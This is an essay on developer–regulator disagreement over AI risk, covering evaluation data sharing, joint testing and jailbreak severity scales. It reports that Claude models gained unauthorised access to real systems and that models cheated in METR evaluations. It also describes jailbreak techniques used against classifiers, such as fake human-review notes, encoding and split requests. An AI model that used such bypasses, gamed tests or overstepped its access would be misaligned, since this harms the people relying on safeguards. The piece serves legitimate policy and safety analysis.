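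FRI's later work on a narrower question is more encouraging. In a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons, it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how a particular test result would change their estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that to happen before 2030. FRI and the nonprofit SecureBio then tested this and concluded that a model released in April 2025 had probably done it already. The test result bore directly on the risk estimate, and the experts had said in advance that it would raise their median estimate fivefold. It would have been better still to ask them again afterwards.

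People also disagree sharply about questions unrelated to catastrophe. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karger and others that found substantial disagreement among experts and the public about AI's economic effects.

Some people may disagree because they haven't encountered the other side's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If reading the arguments makes people worry, sharing them could narrow the disagreement. But people who already worry are more likely to read them, and a survey can't separate the two effects.

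### Scores, transcripts, access and reasons

"Sharing data" can mean anything from sending a single number to letting officials use the model. The table compares four kinds of sharing.

| What the developer shares | What a regulator can settle with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Which result the developer is relying on | Whether the scoring or the time limit shaped it |
| Full transcripts of the test runs | What the model did, including any cheating | What it would have done in other tests |
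| Access to the model | How it does in tests that the regulator picks | How attackers and safeguards will fare after release |
| The reasoning behind the conclusion | Which assumption the two sides disagree about | Whether that assumption is true |

METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the same runs gave more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Anyone who saw only the standard figure would not know this. With the transcripts, a regulator can apply its own scoring rule.

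In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It used two to plan an attack on people with explosives and two to plan an attack on the power grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing each and judged the resulting plans largely viable. But they had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, which matters a great deal for marginal risk. GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had eventually supplied information someone could use in an attack.

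A reader with the transcripts could mark which parts of a plan the model had supplied. The public can't do this, because the published report withholds the prompts and methods to avoid helping attackers. GAO did accept Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the products.

The large number of transcripts is a drawback because a developer can search thousands of pages for the model's refusals while an official searches the same pages for its threats. Agreeing beforehand on what to count, or on a random sample to read, would reduce this selective reading.

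Giving the regulator access to the model is the best way to deal with hidden and missing tests, because the regulator no longer has to guess which tests the developer chose to run. It is also the most demanding kind of sharing, because the regulator needs skilled staff, computing power and time. An official with ten days and a small budget may learn less from the model than from a good set of transcripts.

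Reasons are the easiest thing to share, and only by sharing them can the two sides learn that they disagree about something other than the test. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.2% chance of serious harm because it expects the safeguards to stop 99% of attempts. An official who expects them to stop 90% then knows to test the safeguards, and that another capability test would be a waste of time. The tournament showed that people can explain their reasoning at great length without persuading anyone. But a developer and an official who know where they disagree can still choose a test that addresses that disagreement.

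### What the government keeps to itself

Developers also need regulators to tell them which results would lead officials to restrict a model, and as much as possible about the threats officials have in mind. The US government has been reluctant to publish even the rules of its voluntary testing scheme.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. On the morning of a briefing three days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The administration said some parts of the testing had to stay secret for national security. A spokesperson also said the White House would not necessarily share material with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

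Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release their products.

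Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government soon released 132 pages, but they were almost entirely blacked out. The government then declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details from the letter and its index. One record is the framework, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order that the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners"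 could use a model before its release. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied on exemptions for confidential business information and internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The lists of trusted partners come from the companies' confidential customer lists. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, making the results a poor measure of the model's real abilities.

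The case for keeping the whole framework secret seems weaker. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the government could publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model while withholding anything useful to attackers. Unless these are published, the commentary says, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved a model on its merits or as a favour to the company. They would have the same doubt about a decision to restrict a model.

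Although the framework is withheld from the public, the companies at the August briefing presumably learned a good deal about it. It is unclear how much of the text they have seen since. The framework may also contain nothing alarming. Officials may be withholding it for national security reasons, so nobody can infer from their silence that the rules are bad. Similarly, a regulator that doesn't know which tests a developer ran can't infer a bad result from the developer's silence.

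Clear criteria could help developers and officials reach agreements even if they never agree about the risk, because developers would be less likely to misjudge what the regulator will do. Companies that the White House did not brief are in the worst position because, as Semafor pointed out, they might have to decide whether to join the scheme without having seen its rules.

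## Whether joint procedures narrow disagreement

A joint procedure is a way of testing or judging risk that both sides agree on and either take part in or hand to a third party. Unlike handing over files, it changes how people produce or read the evidence. Which procedure would help depends on why the two sides disagree. For example, rechecking the tests can catch a false report, but it won't resolve a disagreement between two honest people who started with different priors.

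The best evidence comes from two experiments, one on a motorcycle accident case and one on Indian factories. AI companies and governments have done a lot of joint testing, but nobody seems to have recorded what each side believed before and after.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In 1997 Babcock and colleagues tested a simple remedy for self-serving bias. They used the accident case from their earlier experiments, with 49 pairs of business students bargaining for points towards their grades. After reading the file, students in 23 of the pairs read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's decision. They then listed the weaknesses in their own case, without showing the list to the other side. The other 26 pairs went straight from the file to the predictions and the bargaining.

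| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of bidding rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In numbers of pairs, nine of the 26 failed to settle without the list and one of the 23 with it.

Listing weaknesses seems to have removed the bias in people's predictions without making the pairs agree. The published standard errors imply that the gap varied more from pair to pair among those who had done so (a standard deviation of about $29,000, compared with $20,000). But the plaintiff's prediction was now lower than the defendant's about as often as it was higher. A case is easy to settle when the plaintiff expects to receive less than the defendant expects to pay, so random errors block fewer deals than errors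 that favour each side's own case. A similar exercise might therefore help a developer and a regulator reach more agreements even if their estimates stayed far apart.

Telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements in an earlier study, reported in the 1997 review by Babcock and Loewenstein. People who had heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. The warning in the 1997 experiment also described the bias, so the listing probably caused most of the effect.

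Research on other biases supports the same conclusion. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston in which telling people to "consider the opposite" removed the kind of one-sided reading seen in the death-penalty experiment.

Spamann (2024), reviewing this research, writes that listing weaknesses could eliminate both the bias and the failed negotiations. That claim is a little strong for an experiment with 23 treated pairs. The remaining gap was estimated at $4,676, but the true figure could be zero or as high as about $17,000. Hippel and Hoeppner's replication covered the 1995 experiment, not this one.

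Babcock and colleagues raise other caveats besides the students' inexperience. Real negotiators often act for somebody else, whose interests may differ from theirs. Students may also have guessed how the experimenters wanted them to behave. The researchers worried that students would act out the part of a biased litigant, but the warning could also have led students to do what they thought was expected, since it told them in which direction they were likely to be wrong.

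Developers and regulators could easily copy this exercise. Before a meeting about a model, the developer's team would list the best reasons to think the model is dangerous, and the officials the best reasons to think a restriction is unnecessary. In June 2026, Anthropic's list might have started with the exploit code that Fable 5 had produced, and the officials' list with the possibility that weaker models could produce it too. Barrett and colleagues use the same idea when they ask the team behind a safety case to criticise it before anyone else does.

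A company's lawyers might not allow it, though. Babcock and colleagues saw no strategic risk in the lists because neither the opponent nor the judge would read them. Fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, so it can't count on its list staying private. A regulator could promise never to ask for a developer's list, but the promise wouldn't bind a private plaintiff or another state.

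### Auditors the company does not choose

A list of weaknesses won't help an assessor who knowingly misreports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the factories in the study hired and paid private firms to do it. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was well below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them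 only a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent technical agencies to repeat some of the readings without warning. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
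- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much lower ones. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

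Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most because they introduced them together, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Even a 20% re-check rate threatens auditors who cheat repeatedly. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked ($1-0.8^{10}$).

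In a version for AI, a public body would assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and a second team would rerun a random fifth of the tests. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to have an outside auditor by the end of 2026. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will closely resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

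Some of the conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. A second team can measure the same chimney to check the first reading. It can also rerun a cyber test to check the score, but it can't confirm a judgment that the safeguards will hold for a year. Gujarat had many audit firms, while few organisations can test a frontier model, so there would be few testers to assign at random. The factories presumably cleaned up because the regulator could fine or close them once it had reliable reports, whereas the American testing centre has no such power.

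The experiment also concerned false reporting, not sincere disagreement. A developer that believes its model is safe might still believe so after an assigned evaluator finds otherwise. But the regulator would have a number it could trust, and in Gujarat that was enough to change the factories' behavior.

### Opponents who look for a decisive test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. FRI, the forecasting institute behind the tournament on existential risk, organised one on AI in April and May 2023.

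FRI recruited 22 people, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related risks. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

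The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small drop in the concerned group's estimates was only partly due to the discussions. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

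The project ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, whereas the two sides in the tournament may never have properly heard each other. FRI found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more.

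FRI also asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate and survive on their own. For a typical pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. Judging by the questions they came up with, most of the disagreement wasn't about anything the participants expected to learn by 2030.

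The sceptics and the concerned participants were much closer on a broader question. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included severe outcomes short of extinction, such as a huge loss of population or very low wellbeing, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. A good part of the original dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong, although the two groups still disagreed on the original question.

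Researchers who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields give a slightly more hopeful picture. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said the work had shifted someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave an answer classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. Participants were describing their own open-mindedness, so these results deserve some caution.

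A developer and a regulator could search for cruxes even if they don't expect to persuade each other. In a hypothetical case, the developer puts the risk from a model at 2%, the regulator puts it at 20%, and both would restrict the model if they thought the risk was above 10%. They agree on a test and write down beforehand what they would conclude from each result.

| | Developer | Official |
|---|---|---|
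| Chance that the model passes the dangerous-ability test | 10% | 60% |
| Risk if it passes | 11% | 30% |
| Risk if it fails | 1% | 5% |

If the model passes, the gap between their risk estimates will widen slightly to 19 points, but both estimates will be above 10%, so both sides will want a restriction. If it fails, both estimates will be below 10%, and both sides will want a release. They will agree on what to do after either result, even though they still disagree about the risk. Writing the numbers down before the test also makes it harder for the losing side to claim afterwards that the test was flawed.

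This works only if the two sides can find such a test and their thresholds are close. If the developer in the example would restrict the model only above 15%, a pass would leave them disagreeing about what to do.

### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

The closest thing to a joint procedure in AI practice is CAISI and UK AISI's work on developers' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers to attack, before and after release.

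The institutes had far more access than an ordinary user. Anthropic gave them models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. Anthropic also shared internal documents about the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for each request. The two sides were in contact every day during critical phases.

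The testers found that false notes claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers. They also disguised harmful requests with codes and split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that vulnerability. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak.

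Joint testing works well here because a successful attack is easy to verify. Once a tester shows Anthropic how to get through, Anthropic can repeat the attack and see the result, which leaves little to argue about. A failed attack is much less conclusive, because the tester may think another week would have been enough while the developer thinks the safeguard is sound. Anthropic's account doesn't include the institutes' own estimates of the remaining risk, so it shows that the company accepted their discoveries but not that the two sides agreed about how safe the models were.

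Evidence from failed attacks also goes out of date. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that it had found no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its latest defences. The next month, UK AISI developed a method that lets attackers learn from near misses, even when the model's replies reveal only whether a request got through. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A developer relying on the January result and an official who had seen the new method could have interpreted the same test report differently.

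The testers and the developer may have described their joint work on Fable 5 differently. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But according to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in its own report on the model that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These statements can both be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on a limited range of requests, or if Anthropic was describing only the final safeguards. Even so, someone who read only the first statement would get a more favorable impression than someone who read both.

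Pre-release testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. The US government, along with others, had tried to break the safeguards before release, yet it reacted to Amazon's report as if it had learned something alarming. The two sides apparently had no procedure for judging a jailbreak that someone else found after release.

Public institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise for an international network of such institutes, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how teams in different countries could get comparable results from the same model. This could remove disagreements between governments that come from different test set-ups. The exercises provide less evidence about disagreements between developers and regulators,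 because the institutes were comparing methods, not negotiating over a release. Llama was also free to download, so they didn't need a developer's permission to test it.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

A developer can also let an outside group examine its reasoning. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the people and organisations using it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected to parts of Anthropic's argument.

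This kind of partial agreement is easy to overlook. If a reviewer accepts the conclusion mainly because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, while the developer also relies on the model's good behaviour, they will agree only until a more capable model arrives. Publishing the review with the reviewer's reasons lets a regulator anticipate the disagreement.

Reviews after an accident have a different use, because the reviewer can establish what happened. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Such a review can establish whether a model knew it was attacking a real company, or at least what it wrote about this at the time, but not how likely the next incident is.

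Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Unlike an outsider who receives only the finished report, an embedded evaluator could see the tests that the company ran and dropped, the runs it repeated after an unwelcome result, and the arguments that never reached the report.

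Embedded evaluators may come to think like the company. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee still leaned towards the side they worked for, and an embedded evaluator would also spend months among colleagues who believed in the product. The Gujarat experiment suggests that somebody other than the company should choose and pay the evaluators, and that a second team should re-check part of their work. Both changes were part of a package that worked. Letting evaluators report a serious concern to a regulator without the company's permission might also help, though this is only a reasonable guess.

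### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, hoping it would let developers and governments describe these risks in consistent terms. It developed the draft with industry partners and took feedback from the government. Hayum's commentary for CNAS, published while the model was still offline, had proposed another way to judge severity. Both have four axes, and they overlap a good deal.

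| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much more can an attacker do than before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or targets does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long tasks as well as single exchanges? | No separate axis | Depth |

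On Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an assessor scores each axis and adds up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 is "Informational", and levels 1 to 4 are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets the highest score for capability gain, a 4, if it produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0 for breadth. Ease of weaponization measures how much skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and 0 if, for example, a trusted person found it and is keeping it secret.

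If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as severe. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

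Assessors may raise the score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that developers can't fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors could use these reasons to raise a finding that had stopped at zero.

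### Rating the Fable 5 jailbreak

The jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market would apparently score zero if, as Anthropic found, many weaker models could do the same things. An attacker with access to those models would gain nothing from the jailbreak, so the scoring would end at the first axis, before considering how easily other people could find the technique.

CNAS's axes would give a less clear answer. "Unlocks" also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available elsewhere, so the jailbreak would rate low there. But the other three axes would still count, and Hayum proposed no formula for combining them. Using the scale as written, an official worried that several companies had reportedly found jailbreaks at about the same time could point to diffusion, while one worried about AI agents could ask about depth.

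Anthropic's scale measures how much a particular jailbreak helps an attacker, not what it implies about the safeguards as a whole. Even a jailbreak that is useless to an attacker can be evidence about the safeguards. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the safeguards are weak enough for someone to extract a dangerous ability, and that a harmless breach is three times as likely if they are that weak as if they are not. After one harmless breach, the official's estimate should rise to about 14%.

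The same event can be both a failure of the safeguards and a CJS-0, as Anthropic's own rules for its classifiers show. In the same document, the company divides cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited uses to benign ones. It puts exploit development in the second most dangerous category and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Finding flaws that other models can also find belongs in a much milder category. By these rules, most of what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report may have been fairly innocent, but the exploit code looks like something the classifiers were supposed to stop.

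One of the draft's reasons for raising a score, the lack of a quick fix, might even apply, because Katie Moussouris had argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was defending the company and probably would not have wanted a higher rating, but an official could quote her to support one.

### The argument over the baseline

There are good reasons to measure a jailbreak against existing tools. Without a baseline, a jailbroken model that repeated a textbook exercise could get the same rating as one that found a new way into a bank's systems. Officials would soon learn to ignore the ratings, or would shut down models over trivial findings. Blocking a common ability also hinders defenders, who search for flaws to fix them. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, and points out that the US government has long said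 that responsible disclosure of flaws is usually in the national interest.

The baseline is open to the same objections as marginal risk in general. Suppose that in January only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, and a jailbreak that unlocks this ability scores 4 for capability gain. In June, a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The same jailbreak now scores zero, although attackers are better equipped than they were in January. The rating correctly measures what this jailbreak adds, but anyone who treats it as a measure of overall danger will wrongly conclude that the danger has fallen.

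Choosing the comparison tools also takes judgment. Anthropic's draft counts scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources". An assessor has to decide whether a weaker model is comparable to Fable 5 if it finds the flaw once in fifty attempts and Fable 5 finds it every time. The assessor also has to decide how much help to give the weaker model. If a tester shows it which file contains the flaw, it may do as well as a much better model that had to search the whole program. A developer that wants a low rating has a reason to be more generous to the weaker model than an official who wants a high one.

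The answer may be to have somebody else run the comparison, as CAISI and the NSA would under the standing process Hayum proposed. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. If this process had existed in June, officials would have had their own test results on whether weaker models could do the same, instead of relying on Anthropic's. Both sides could still have disputed the results, but they would have been discussing the same tests.

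The timing of an agreement on a scale also matters. Some people in the accident case read the evidence before they knew their roles. Developers and officials can't do that, but they can agree on a scale before they know which model the next jailbreak will affect or how serious it will be. Anthropic wrote its draft with partners that also sell AI models, just after a dispute in which the zero rule would have helped Anthropic. The rule may still be right, but officials have reason to test the draft on several past jailbreaks before they accept it, including some where they and the developer agreed about the danger.

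It is unclear whether any government has adopted either scale. Even with a shared scale, a developer and a regulator could both rate a jailbreak as medium and still disagree about whether to take the model offline. Hayum wants a stronger and faster response to a more severe jailbreak, and lists options that range from a patch to cutting off public access, but he does not say which rating should lead to which response.
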